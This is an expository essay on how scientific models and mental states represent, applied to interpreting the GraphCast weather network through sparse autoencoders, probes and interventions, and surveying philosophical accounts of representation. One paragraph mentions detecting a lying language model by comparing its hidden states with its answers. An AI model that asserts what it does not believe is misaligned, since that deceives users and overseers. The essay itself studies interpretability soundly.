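# Scientific representation and mental representation, and what the difference means for interpreting neural networks

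## Two questions about what a neural network represents

Scientific representation is the relation between a model and the thing it models that lets people use the model to learn about that thing. A tide table represents the sea in this way. Mental representation is the relation between a state of mind, such as a percept or a belief, and what that state is about. Artificial neural networks, which are computer programs that learn a task from examples, can be described in both ways. Scientists use them as models of proteins or the weather, and researchers also look inside them for states that stand for things, much as neuroscientists look inside brains. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, notes that neuroscientists use the word "representation" broadly and without controversy, while philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists dispute it.

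One network shows why the two descriptions need separating. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez et al., 2022) describes a weather forecaster built at Google DeepMind. It takes in the state of the world's weather now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours from now. Each state is a list of numbers, with 227 for each of the 1,038,240 points on a grid covering the globe. Five of the 227 describe the surface, such as the temperature two metres above the ground. The rest give six quantities, such as wind and humidity, at each of 37 levels of the atmosphere. Feeding each prediction back in as input extends the forecast to ten days. In the paper's tests, GraphCast beat the best conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures.

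Forecasters now depend on networks of this kind. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that the US National Hurricane Center began using a newer Google DeepMind model in its official forecasts in 2025. One hurricane researcher told Meszaros that it was a little uncomfortable not to know why the model gets the right answer.

These forecasters take the network to represent the atmosphere. A certain number in the output stands for the air pressure off Florida at six o'clock because the people who built the network, and the people who use it, read it that way. A separate question is whether any of the millions of numbers computed between input and output stand for a hurricane for the network itself, in the sense that they function as a marker of a hurricane while the network produces its forecast. Convention among forecasters can't settle this, because relabelling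 the columns of the output file would change what the numbers stand for to users without changing the computation.

### Inside the network

A neural network performs a long series of calculations on a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. The hidden states are the numbers that the intermediate layers produce. In GraphCast they sit on a mesh of 40,962 points spread over the globe, with 512 numbers at each point, or about 21 million per layer. Each of the 16 layers adds a correction to the hidden state it receives, so x becomes x + F(x), where F is the function the layer has learned. A final step turns the last hidden state back into a weather map.

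A training program sets the network's weights automatically. It repeatedly compares the network's predictions with the recorded weather and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast's 36.7 million weights on 39 years of reconstructed past weather, measuring error as the average squared difference between predicted and recorded values. Engineers gave the network no definition of a hurricane and no labels showing where hurricanes were, so it is a real question whether anything inside it corresponds to hurricanes.

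In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) first trained a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites the 512 numbers at a mesh point as a sum of at most 32 patterns from a stock of 4,096. They then trained probes, which are simple predictors that estimate a given quantity from the hidden states. Each probe used the strength α of one pattern at one point to compute p = σ(aα + b), the probability that a tropical cyclone covered that point. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and training fits a and b to maps on which people had marked real cyclones. The best pattern, number 3243, had an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single number among the original 512. F1 balances missed cyclones against false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

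A probe shows that a hidden state contains information, but not that the network uses it. Researchers can test for use with an intervention, which means deliberately changing a hidden state and observing how the output changes. MacMillan and Ouellette reran GraphCast's forecast of Hurricane Ida in August 2021 and increased or decreased pattern 3243 at the eighth layer by 5, 10 or 50 per cent at every six-hour step for ten days. Increasing it produced a stronger storm and decreasing it a weaker one, on roughly the same path. Every change produced a believable hurricane except the 50 per cent increase, which made the storm grow to a physically unrealistic strength.

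### Vehicle, target and content

The vehicle of a representation is the thing that does the representing, such as a map, an equation or a pattern of activity. The target is the thing represented. The content is what the vehicle conveys about the target, which can be true or false.

Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, in October 2026. According to Meszaros, conventional models had at first predicted that it would head for south-eastern Louisiana. The target of those early forecasts was Isaias, the vehicles were the models' output numbers, and the content was that the storm would head for Louisiana. Because that content was false, the forecasts misrepresented Isaias, but they still represented it, which a string of random digits would not. Google DeepMind's model had the path right from the start but did less well on the storm's strength than the Hurricane Center's blend of several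 models, so a single forecast can be more accurate in one part of its content than in another.

Philosophers have long distinguished vehicle from content, and Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, recommended the distinction to researchers who study the insides of networks. Williams counts the thing outside the network as the content, so for a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Separating the target from the content makes it easier to describe a map that misrepresents its territory.

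All three are easy to state for GraphCast's input and output, because people fixed them in advance. For the hidden states, researchers have to discover them, and neither the vehicle nor the content is obvious. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find patterns in GraphCast's hidden states and compared them with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. A cyclone's position, its intensity and the shape of its pressure field each related to several patterns, and position and pressure shared some of them. When Liu and colleagues retrained the autoencoder from different random starting points, the individual patterns changed, but their general arrangement recurred. The vehicle for a cyclone may therefore be a group of patterns, and which group researchers find depends partly on the autoencoder.

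They found that in earlier layers, the pattern that best matched a cyclone's position fitted the storm's current position, while in deeper layers the best pattern more closely fitted its position six hours later. The content of such a pattern could be "there is a cyclone here" or "there will be a cyclone here". The area a cyclone covers now usually overlaps considerably with the area it will cover in six hours, so a pattern that matches one also partly matches the other, and the correlation alone is not enough to determine the content. The output file does not have this ambiguity because its labels include the time.

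### The loose use of "representation", and the two uses of "feature"

Machine-learning researchers often use "representation" to mean any transformed version of the input, which is a much weaker relation than either described so far. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) puts this sense at the first of three levels of strictness, where any non-constant function of some data counts as a representation of that data. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are.

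MacMillan and Ouellette also trained an autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random, untrained weights. The copy's patterns still followed daily and seasonal cycles, because the weather data fed into it follows them. On the loose usage, then, even this untrained network represents the weather. But its users could not learn tomorrow's weather from it, and there is no reason to think that its hidden states serve any function for the network itself.

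Using "represent" to mean "carry information about" lets engineers compare the hidden states of different networks, for instance by how neatly they separate one factor from another, without first settling a philosophical dispute. But Baker and colleagues note that this usage leaves out misrepresentation and doesn't pick out a single content. Someone wearing glasses that flip the image will reach to the left for an object on the right, and it is natural to explain the mistake by saying that their visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet the visual system carries as much information with the glasses as without them, so a notion based on information alone can't account for the error. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture, so on this usage it represents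 all of them at once. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, suspect that researchers use the word "represent" because they assume that hidden states do more than carry information.

The word "feature" causes a different problem, because researchers use it for both vehicles and contents. In *Zoom In* (2020), an influential essay on networks that classify images, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues write that features "are connected by weights". Weights connect parts of a network, so features in this sense are vehicles. Later they discuss a single unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and insist that it is not responding to "some subtle shared feature". Any feature that cats and cars shared would be a property of cats and cars, so here a feature is a content. Williams pointed out this double use and also found it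 in *Toy models of superposition* (2022), where Elhage and colleagues mostly use "feature" for things in the world, such as a dog's snout, but occasionally for directions in the network's space of hidden states.

Most readers can tell from the context which sense is meant, but having two senses can make it easy to miss the difference between two research questions. One is what contents a network represents (dogs, or only fluffy things?), and the other is which vehicles carry those contents (single units, or combinations?). Answering them may need different methods. The phrase "cyclone feature" mixes the two questions because it names a vehicle by the content someone believes it has. MacMillan and Ouellette themselves raise the worry that a pattern that is active around hurricanes might only be responding to strongly rotating air at certain latitudes. A reader who commented on Williams's post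 thought the confusion between vehicles and contents was the lesser problem, and found it harder to distinguish the features that researchers identify by their statistics from those they identify by their effect on the computation.

Stating which sense of representation is meant does not always prevent confusion between the two. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) explicitly defines scientific rather than mental representation, and uses Newton's variable m, which stands for mass, as an example. Yet one of the definition's two conditions is that removing or altering a part of the model must remove or alter the role that the concept plays in the prediction. This condition concerns the model's internal workings, and is closer to what philosophers of mind require of a brain state than to what a user requires of a map. Duede (2023) argues in *The Representational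 Status of Deep Learning Models* that talk about deep learning in general involves such a confusion.

### What depends on the answers

An inner representation need not be mental. It is a state inside a system that stands for something for that system, whether or not the system has a mind. The parts of the brain that regulate blood pressure may well contain such states, even though the person has no beliefs about their blood pressure. A belief requires an attitude towards a content as well as the content itself. Williams and colleagues point out that believing that the house is on fire is quite different from intending to bring that about, though the proposition is the same. Calling a hidden state a belief therefore attributes both a content and an attitude to the network.

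Researchers sometimes use the stronger word without intending the stronger claim. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) converted the hidden states of GraphCast and two other weather networks into weather maps after each layer. The large-scale weather settled first and the finer detail later. They call each map the model's "current belief", a phrase from work on language models, and explain it as the best prediction the network could make at that depth. In this sense, the phrase describes a forecast in progress and doesn't imply that the network has a mind.

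If pattern 3243 does mark cyclones inside GraphCast, an engineer can start there when investigating why the network underrated a storm. This is a model-directed reading, which interprets a hidden state to learn how the network works. A meteorologist may hope for a world-directed reading, which interprets the hidden state to learn how the atmosphere works. The engineer's evidence is not enough for that. Some of the patterns that MacMillan and Ouellette found follow the layout of GraphCast's own mesh and often have nothing to do with the weather, so they are a discovery about the network rather than the atmosphere.

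Still, there is some basis for this hope. Google DeepMind's newer model predicts cyclone intensity from data on a 28-kilometre grid, a hundred times coarser than traditional models use. The company's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) acknowledges that how the model does this is an open research question. The network may exploit regularities in the records of past storms that meteorologists would find unremarkable. Or coarse data may contain more information about a storm's core than anyone had supposed, in which case the hidden states might teach meteorologists something. Beylich and colleagues list a similar range of possibilities for weather networks in general: interpolation between past situations, an implicit solution of the known equations, or a new representation of the physics.

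Whether a network has beliefs matters more for language models, the networks behind chatbots, than for a weather model such as GraphCast. Developers would like to catch a language model lying by comparing its hidden states with its answers. Lying is usually defined as asserting something one does not believe, so the method needs hidden states that are beliefs, or something close to them. Finding a hidden state that varies with whether a sentence is true would not by itself show that the state is a belief, just as finding a pattern in GraphCast that varies with the weather would not show that GraphCast has beliefs about the weather.

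## How a scientific model represents its target

To find out how powerful an engine a liner needs to sail faster, a naval engineer can build a small copy of the hull, tow it through a tank of water, measure the drag and use the result to work out the drag on the full-size liner at sea. Philosophers call this surrogative inference, which means reasoning about a model to draw a conclusion about its target. According to Nguyen and Frigg's *Scientific Representation* (2022), this is what separates a model from a mere label. Physicists can learn about atoms by studying models of them, but not by studying the word "atom".

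A theory of scientific representation has to explain how such inferences are possible. It also has to fit three other facts. First, the model hull represents the liner, but not vice versa. Second, a model can be wrong and still represent its target, like the early forecasts of Hurricane Isaias or J. J. Thomson's "plum pudding" model of the atom, which puts the electric charge in the wrong places. Third, some models have no target, such as a model of a ship that nobody ever builds.

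Nguyen and Frigg therefore distinguish what makes something a representation from what makes a representation accurate. Much of the disagreement about whether models must resemble their targets comes from confusing the two.

### Similarity and isomorphism

The oldest answer, which goes back at least to Plato, is that a representation resembles its target. In the simplest version, a model represents a system because the two share properties. This directly explains surrogative inference. If the model hull and the liner have the same shape, an engineer who sees the model's bow throw up a steep wave has some reason to expect the same of the liner.

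Any two things share some property. A mug and a dog, for example, may both be in East London. The philosopher Ronald Giere therefore proposed in 1988 that a claim of similarity has to specify in what respects and to what degree two things are similar. For example, the positions and velocities of the Earth and the Moon are very close to those of two particles in a simple Newtonian model. The degree matters because models seldom match their targets exactly. Engineers built a scale model of San Francisco Bay whose Froude number, a measure of how a current's inertia compares with gravity, was close but not equal to the real bay's. The philosopher Wendy Parker suggested that the two still share the imprecise property of having a Froude number between p − ε and p + ε. This works for numbers, but it is harder to see what the interval would be when an economist compares a perfectly rational agent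 with an ordinary shopper.

Isomorphism is a more exact kind of resemblance, between the arrangements of things rather than the things themselves. A structure, in the mathematical sense, is a set of objects with relations defined on them. An isomorphism between structures A and B is a function f that pairs each object in A with a different object in B, leaves nothing in B unpaired, and preserves the relations. This means that a relation R holds between a and b in A exactly when its counterpart R′ holds between f(a) and f(b) in B. Nguyen and Frigg give the example of a grandfather, his daughter and her son, ordered by "is a descendant of", and three books of different lengths, ordered by "has fewer pages than". An isomorphism pairs the grandson with the shortest book, the daughter with the middle one and the grandfather with the longest, so every fact about descent matches a fact about length.

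The best case for isomorphism comes from mathematical physics. If a model is a mathematical structure and its target has the same structure, that would explain how physicists can learn about the world from calculations. But an ocean liner is not a set of objects with relations on it, and it has no single structure. A family, for example, has a different structure if the relation of interest is who plays a musical instrument. Defenders can reply that modellers decide which parts and relations of the target matter, and that the model has to match the structure they choose. Nguyen and Frigg think this reply is workable, but it means that isomorphism alone is not enough for representation, because someone also has to choose the structure.

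Most models also can't meet the requirement of an exact match. Engineers, for example, treat water in a pipe as a continuous fluid, although it consists of molecules. Some philosophers have therefore weakened the requirement. Steven French, James Ladyman and others proposed partial isomorphism, which sorts the features of a model into those that correspond to the target, those that don't, and those whose status nobody yet knows. When physicists model a gas as billiard balls, the balls' mass and velocity correspond to something in the gas and their colour doesn't. Whether other properties correspond is still unknown, which can prompt new research. Andreas Bartels defends homomorphism, a mapping that preserves relations but need not be one-to-one, so parts of the target can go unmatched.

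### Suárez's arguments against resemblance

Suárez (2003), in *Scientific Representation*, argued that no theory based on similarity or isomorphism can explain what representation is. The argument depends on a distinction between the means of representation and its constituents. The means is whatever relation people use to reason from a model to its target. The constituents are what make the model a representation of that target. Suárez accepts that similarity and isomorphism are common means but denies that either is a constituent.

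Representations do not always use resemblance, even as a means. The lines on the London Tube map connect in the same way as the real lines, so a traveller who works out where to change trains is using a resemblance. But the traveller also needs to know that the light blue line stands for the Victoria line. Nguyen and Frigg point out that this is pure convention, since the Victoria line is not light blue.

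A second argument, which Suárez takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, is that representation differs logically from similarity and isomorphism. Similarity is symmetric, because if the model hull is similar to the liner, the liner is similar to the model hull. It is also reflexive, because everything is similar to itself. Isomorphism has both properties and is also transitive, while representation has none of the three.

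In *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*, Suárez gives the example of a graph of the Forth Rail Bridge near Edinburgh. The graph represents the bridge, and the bridge is an emblem of the city, but the graph doesn't represent the city. The bridge also doesn't represent the graph, and the graph doesn't represent itself.

Misrepresentation is a more serious problem. Suppose that a model represents a liner as having a flat bottom only if model and liner both have flat bottoms. Then the model can never be wrong about this, because if the liner's bottom is not flat, the model does not represent it as flat. By the same reasoning, Thomson's false model of the atom would not count as a model of the atom at all. Suárez adds that people can mistake a model's target, for instance by taking a portrait to show somebody who merely looks like the sitter.

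The remaining arguments are that resemblance is neither sufficient nor necessary for representation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and isn't trying to draw anyone, so its track does not represent him, however good the likeness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* gives a similar example involving isomorphism, in which someone writes down an arbitrary equation that happens to match how water temperature affects the breeding of a fish in the Rocky Mountains. Resemblance is not necessary either, because scientists treat many models as representing systems whose structure the models don't share.

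Defenders of resemblance have answers to some of these objections. On some psychological accounts, similarity is not symmetric, though everything is still similar to itself. Otávio Bueno and Steven French argue that if models had no partial isomorphism to their targets, their success "would be nothing short of a miracle". Ghins, in *The structural view of representation*, holds that a transfer of structure from the target to the model is necessary but not sufficient for a representation to succeed. These answers make a good case that resemblance often explains why a model works, but a much weaker case that resemblance makes it a model of one thing rather than another, which is the claim Suárez mainly disputed.

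### Adding the scientist

The ant's track doesn't represent Churchill because nobody uses it to stand for him. Giere's later formula includes a user: "S uses X to represent W for purposes P". S is a scientist or a group of scientists, X is the model, W is a part of the world and P is what they want to find out. Scientists use the model by proposing that it is similar to W in stated respects and degrees. This gives representation a direction, because they propose something about W on the basis of X, and it allows for error, because the proposal can be false.

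The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) objects that in Giere's version of the similarity view, the scientist's intentions alone make a model represent its target. Giere conceded that exploiting similarities is "probably not the only way" to represent something, and if there are other ways, representation can't consist in similarity. Adam Toon thinks that appealing to scientists is a promising way to defend the similarity view, but argues that Giere's version fails to capture what they do when they use a model. A defender of Giere can give up similarity as the definition of representation and keep it as a standard of accuracy. Even then, the Tube map's colours are a difficulty, because a traveller can draw true conclusions from them although light blue doesn't resemble the Victoria line.

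Many readers took Bas van Fraassen's 1980 book *The Scientific Image* to say that theories represent by being isomorphic to the patterns in measurements. In 2008 van Fraassen, too, argued that representation depends on use. One thing represents another as being a certain way only because people make, use or understand it to do so. On this view, a graph of rising temperatures represents a warming climate because climate scientists use it that way, and how closely the curve matches the measurements affects how well it represents the warming. The principle rules out the ant's track and the accidental equation. But it applies to caricatures as much as to climate models, so it doesn't explain how scientists get new information from the representations they use.

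R. I. G. Hughes addressed that problem in 1997 by dividing the use of a model into denotation, demonstration and interpretation. For example, an astronomer who wants to know where the Moon will be next month lets two points in a Newtonian model denote the Earth and the Moon, demonstrates by calculation where the Moon's point will be after a month, and interprets the result as a position in the real sky. Hughes's account doesn't require the points to resemble the Earth and the Moon, and it shows that the new information comes from the calculation.

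Suárez considers this account the closest to the inferential one but raises two objections. First, only something that exists can be denoted, so a nineteenth-century model of the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light, would not represent anything. Second, the account requires somebody to carry out the demonstration, but a gallery visitor can see that a painting represents something without being able to draw any conclusions from it. Goodman had already offered a reply to the first objection. A "picture of a unicorn" can mean a picture that stands for some unicorn, which is impossible, or a picture of a certain kind, a unicorn-picture, of which there are many. Suárez calls this solution cunning but objects that it makes representing fictions different in kind from representing real things.

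### A model ship in four steps

Nguyen and Frigg build on Goodman's distinction in their DEKI account, named for its four parts: denotation, exemplification, keying up and imputation. They define a model as an object together with an interpretation, which pairs features of the object with features of the subject being studied. The pairing is trivial for a model of a ship's hull, where the model's bow corresponds to the ship's bow. It is less obvious for the hydraulic machine that the economists Bill Phillips and Walter Newlyn built to model an economy, in which the flow of water stands for the flow of money and a litre might stand for a million units of currency. The interpretation alone makes the machine an economy-model in Goodman's sense, even if it stands for no actual economy.

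The engineer first makes the model hull denote, or stand for, a particular liner, the SS Monterey. Exemplification then selects the features that matter. A thing exemplifies a feature when it has that feature and refers to it. In a paint shop, a swatch of royal blue exemplifies its colour but not its weight of ten grams. In a geometry lesson, the same swatch might exemplify its rectangular shape. Likewise, the model hull exemplifies its resistance to the water when it is in a towing tank, but not when it is displayed in a travel agent's window.

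The key is a rule for converting features of the model into features to ascribe to the target. For ships the rule is complicated, and William Froude, a nineteenth-century British engineer, worked out most of it. Froude split a ship's resistance into friction and wave-making resistance. To measure friction, he towed planks with different coatings, such as varnish, paraffin wax and tin foil, and arrived at the formula f × S × V^1.825, where V is the speed, S is the wetted area, and f depends on the length and roughness of the surface. The engineer tows the model, measures its total resistance and subtracts the friction given by the formula, which leaves the model's wave-making resistance.

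A model and a ship of the same shape make the same pattern of waves when their speeds are in the ratio of the square roots of their lengths. For a model at a scale of 1:100, the ship's speed must therefore be √100, or 10, times the model's. At these corresponding speeds, the ratio of the wave-making resistances equals the ratio of the weights of water the two hulls displace, which is 100³, or one million. Suppose the engineer tows the model at one metre per second and measures 1.6 newtons of resistance, of which the formula attributes 1.3 to friction. The remaining 0.3 newtons of wave-making resistance correspond to 300,000 newtons for the liner at ten metres per second, or about 19 knots. Multiplying by the scale alone would give only 30 newtons. The engineer then uses the formula to calculate the liner's friction and adds it to the 300,000 newtons.

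In the last step, imputation, the engineer ascribes the resulting figure to the liner. If the engineer misread a gauge, or if Froude's rules do not hold for this hull, the model misrepresents the liner. But it still represents the liner, because representing requires only that someone ascribe a feature to the target, not that the target have it.

Froude's rules work because the model and the liner have the same shape and, at the right speeds, make the same waves. Nguyen and Frigg accept these likenesses but argue that the key is not just similarity, because citing the likenesses does little to explain how the engineer gets from 0.3 newtons to 300,000. Litmus paper is a clearer example, since it indicates acid by turning red and redness is nothing like acidity. They also admit that their account can't specify the key to any given model. They leave that to the scientists who use the model,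 so an engineer can learn from the account which questions to answer, but not the answers.

### Starting from the inferences

The accounts so far try to explain surrogative inference by likeness, denotation or a key. Inferential accounts start from the inferences themselves. In the 2004 version, Suárez sets out two conditions that any scientific representation must meet. It must have representational force, the capacity to lead a competent and informed user to think of the target. This capacity depends on how people intend to use the representation. The representation must also allow such a user to draw specific inferences about the target.

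Suárez uses objects on a desk to illustrate why representation needs both force and the capacity to support inferences. Suppose I decide that a sheet of paper represents the sea and two pens represent ships. Someone who moves the pens can then infer that the ships' paths may cross and that the ships may collide. If I decide instead that the pens represent the sea and the paper represents the ships, the arrangement still has force because I have chosen a target, but it supports far fewer inferences.

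The inferences need not lead to true conclusions. A viewer who correctly reads a photograph of Suárez waving a Union Jack at a royal parade might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that he is British.

Suárez deliberately offers no deeper explanation of why some objects support inferences about others. Gabriele Contessa complained that this makes successful inference as mysterious as "soothsaying or divination". Contessa proposed instead that users interpret the model by taking each relevant object and property in it to denote exactly one in the target. This explains the inferences, but it requires the tight match that made isomorphism implausible. For example, physicists use an Ising model with infinitely many sites to explain how water boils, but a pan of water has only finitely many molecules for those sites to denote.

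In *Deflationary representation, inference, and practice*, Suárez defends the refusal to analyse representation further by comparing representation to truth. Some philosophers hold that there is nothing to say about truth in general beyond platitudes about how people use the word "true", and Suárez takes the same view of "represents". Nguyen and Frigg reply that truth should be compared to accurate representation, not to representation itself. They add that even if nothing more can be said about models in general, one can still ask what licenses the inferences from a particular model. Suárez partly answers this question in later work, where he says that the inferences typically need a model with internal structure, users who think of its parts in terms of the target's parts, and norms in the relevant science for which inferences are correct. Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural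 Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, reads Suárez's 2024 book as continuing in this direction by tying representation to the social practices that maintain such norms.

Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, say much more about what those practices involve. On their account, a model represents a target if and only if it has scientifically justified consequences that answer questions about the target. Their example is a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra each used to study predators and prey:

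dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

Here x is the number of prey and y the number of predators. The prey multiply at the rate α and the predators eat them at the rate βxy. The predators increase at the rate δxy and die or leave at the rate γ. An ecologist who wants to conclude from these equations that real populations can remain stable needs five entitlements, which are claims that the scientific community has to establish:

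- Derivation: the result follows from the model. When x = γ/δ and y = α/β, both rates of change are zero, so the numbers stay constant.
- Characterisation: background knowledge supports the interpretation of the model's parts. Ecologists questioned whether αx could stand for the growth of prey, because without predators it lets the prey multiply for ever.
- Relevance: under that interpretation, the model can answer the question at hand, with no more simplification than the question allows.
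- Measurement: scientists have a sound way of measuring the quantities and of setting α, β, γ and δ.
- No Defeaters: no known fact refutes the conclusion or breaks the link between the model and the world, as an epidemic among the predators might.

The list helps identify exactly what people disagree about. For example, two ecologists can agree on the algebra and still disagree about whether αx describes any animal. Kieval uses the list to ask whether a network trained with little input from theory could have all five items, and doubts that one could.

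It is less clear that the account does without representation, as Khalifa and colleagues intend. If x has to stand for the number of prey before anyone can conclude anything about prey, then Characterisation seems to bring denotation into the account, which they call the smuggling objection. They reply that scientists can interpret x in ordinary language, and that the meaning of words is a separate topic from how models represent. On this view, saying that x "denotes" the prey expresses something about the inferences scientists are entitled to draw, rather than citing a further relation that justifies them. Sartori (2026), in *Smugglers of reference*, argues that the reply fails and that an account of this kind can't avoid denotation.

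### How a false model can teach

The prey that multiply for ever are an idealisation, a deliberate distortion that makes the model easier to handle. Models differ greatly in how idealised they are. Duede contrasts an ordinary linear regression, in which nearly every variable corresponds to something researchers have measured, with a lattice gas, in which fluid moves in discrete steps around a grid. Physicists have used lattice gases to study large-scale patterns of flow, even though the grid does not describe what fluids are made of.

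Toy models are at the far end of this range because they are extremely simple as well as highly idealised. One of the best known is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of racial segregation. Counters of two kinds sit on a chequerboard with some empty squares, and a counter moves whenever too small a share of its neighbours are of its own kind. The counters stop moving only when the board is segregated. Sullivan observes in *Do ML models represent their targets?* that no city is like this. In the model, moving costs nothing, any empty square is available, there is no institutional racism, and everybody acts on a single preference.

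James Nguyen argued in 2020 that Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation accurately represents a city, given the right key, although on the simple similarity view it would hardly represent one at all. Segregation is inevitable in the model, and the key converts this into the claim that a city whose residents have a weak preference about their neighbours' race is susceptible to segregation. The key also turns a specific fact about the board into a less specific claim about the city. The claim may be true even of a well-integrated city, just as a dry forest can be susceptible to fire without burning.

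Nguyen illustrates the general point with a colour-inverted photograph of Barack Obama. It looks much less like Obama than the original does, but a viewer who knows how to reverse the colours can draw the same conclusions from it. The example is persuasive because the rule for reversing the colours is exact and doesn't depend on what anyone hopes to find. Modellers have more freedom in choosing a key for Schelling's board. If they could choose it after seeing which claims about cities were true, they could make any model come out accurate, so they need an independent reason for their choice.

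Many philosophers draw the more modest conclusion that the board gives a how-possibly explanation, meaning that it shows how segregation could arise from mild preferences, but not that it arose that way in any actual city. To explain segregation in Chicago, researchers would need evidence from outside the model about what residents want and why they move. They would still need that evidence if they used Nguyen's key, because susceptibility to segregation is not a cause of it in any particular case. But the key does explain how someone can learn a truth from a board that is false in almost every detail.

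Philosophers also disagree about whether the false details represent anything. Angela Potochnik holds that idealisations misrepresent their targets and that this falsehood plays a positive role. Insa Lawler holds that idealisations are not part of what the model represents and only help scientists extract the truths it contains. Natalia Carrillo and Tarja Knuuttila set aside the question of representation and treat models as tools for investigation.

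### What users settle and what they don't

On most of these accounts, though not the simplest resemblance theories, what a model represents depends partly on people and their purposes. Suárez points out that a spiral staircase can represent the mechanics of a spring or the structure of DNA, depending on who is using it and for what. Nguyen and Frigg mention that police in Chicago have used models of epidemics to represent crime. The staircase and the equations stay the same when the target changes. Even Ghins, who insists on shared structure, describes representation as an action involving a user and a context. Some philosophers go further and derive scientific representation entirely from its users' states of mind.

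A model's purpose also helps determine what counts as accurate. Navigators can still use Ptolemy's Earth-centred model of the heavens because it gives the positions of stars and planets in the night sky accurately enough for navigation. The same model is badly inaccurate for an astronomer who wants to explain why the planets appear where they do.

Users' decisions don't determine whether their conclusions are true, or how much a model allows anyone to infer. On Suárez's account, a model's capacity to support inferences depends on its internal structure and remains even if nobody draws those inferences. An engineer who misreads the graph of the Forth Rail Bridge may wrongly conclude that the graph is inaccurate, or that it doesn't represent the bridge at all.

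## How an inner state of a mind or brain represents

A spiral staircase can represent a spring to one person and DNA to another, because people decide what to use it for. Nobody decides what the cells in a rat's brain are used for. Certain cells in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, fire when the rat is in a particular place, and the rat depends on them to find its way to food. Neuroscientists say these "place cells" represent places. But rats found food before anyone studied their brains, so if the cells represent places for the rat, something other than a scientist's decision must make it so.

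Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, explains why at least some inner states must have content that doesn't depend on anyone interpreting them. The word "cat" is about cats because it makes people think about cats. If a brain state got its meaning in the same way, some part of the brain would have to act as the user, reading the state and understanding it. That understanding would consist of further states with meanings, which would need another user, and so on forever.

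Honeybees show how a signal can have meaning even if those who respond to it don't understand it. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances, and the direction and duration of the dance correspond to the direction and distance of the nectar. The bees that watch only need to be disposed to fly in the matching direction for the matching distance. Shea, who takes this strategy from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, holds that their reaction is part of what gives the dance its meaning, so the reaction can't depend on their already knowing that meaning.

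A botanist can count a tree's rings to learn its age, but Martínez (2025) points out in *Mental Representation* that nothing in the tree reads them, so they represent its age only to the botanist. Martínez raises a similar worry about V4, a part of the visual cortex that responds to colour. If scientists decided when V4's activity counts as accurate, the resulting theory would describe what that activity represents for scientists. Frances Egan's deflationary account accepts something close to this, but most of the theories below are meant to explain what the activity represents for the animal.

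### Representations and relays

A state can affect what an animal does without representing anything. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey argued that a theory must explain what job a state has to do in a system to count as a representation, as well as what gives it its content. *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) describes two limits that Ramsey places on the answer. The job must somewhat resemble what people ordinarily call representing, such as what maps and memories do. The requirement also can't be so strict that it excludes useful cases, or so loose that almost everything meets it.

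Ramsey thinks that neuroscientists are often too quick to call something a representation. They find a cell that some condition reliably activates, and conclude that the cell represents that condition. But the immune system reliably reacts to infections, and nobody says that its function is to represent them. Ramsey calls states that merely react in this way "relay switches". According to *Representation Re-construed* (Akagi, 2018), his targets include the edge-detecting cells of the visual cortex, the cells that respond to flies in a frog's brain and the mechanism that detects prey in a Venus flytrap. If the flytrap's mechanism counts as a representation, we learn very little about thinking from the claim that it involves representations.

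When a row of dominoes falls, the second tile's fall indicates that the first has fallen and makes the third fall. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, argue that calling the second tile a representation of the first adds nothing, because the second tile's fall is enough to explain the third's. They conclude that a representation must be able to occur without the thing it represents. For example, a person who mistakes a piece of rope for a snake represents a snake when there is none.

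Ward applies Ramsey's demand to states that direct behaviour. When a nerve cell in the spine fires, a muscle contracts, but it would be odd to say that the firing represents the command "contract". On Ward's account, a state that directs behaviour is a representation only if it can help produce the same outcome through different behaviours, and so isn't tied to a particular movement.

Some philosophers think Ramsey dismisses simple detectors too quickly. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* argues that even a state with one fixed effect can represent, and that an experiment can show this by changing the information the state carries without changing its causal role. For example, an experimenter could stock a frog's tank with moving specks that are not food. The frog's brain would work as before and the frog would still snap at them, but it would starve. The frog's usual success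 therefore depends on what its inner state correlates with in the world, which a description of the wiring leaves out.

### The disjunction problem

Informational theories start from the fact that inner states correlate with outside conditions. In Shea's definition, one thing's being in state F carries information about another's being in state G if and only if P(G | F) ≠ P(G), meaning that F makes G more or less probable. In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske set a stricter standard, under which a state indicates a condition only if, given certain background circumstances, the probability of the condition is 1 whenever the state occurs. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor in a neighbourhood where only visitors ring doorbells. If people started making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels began to ring them, the sound would no longer indicate a visitor.

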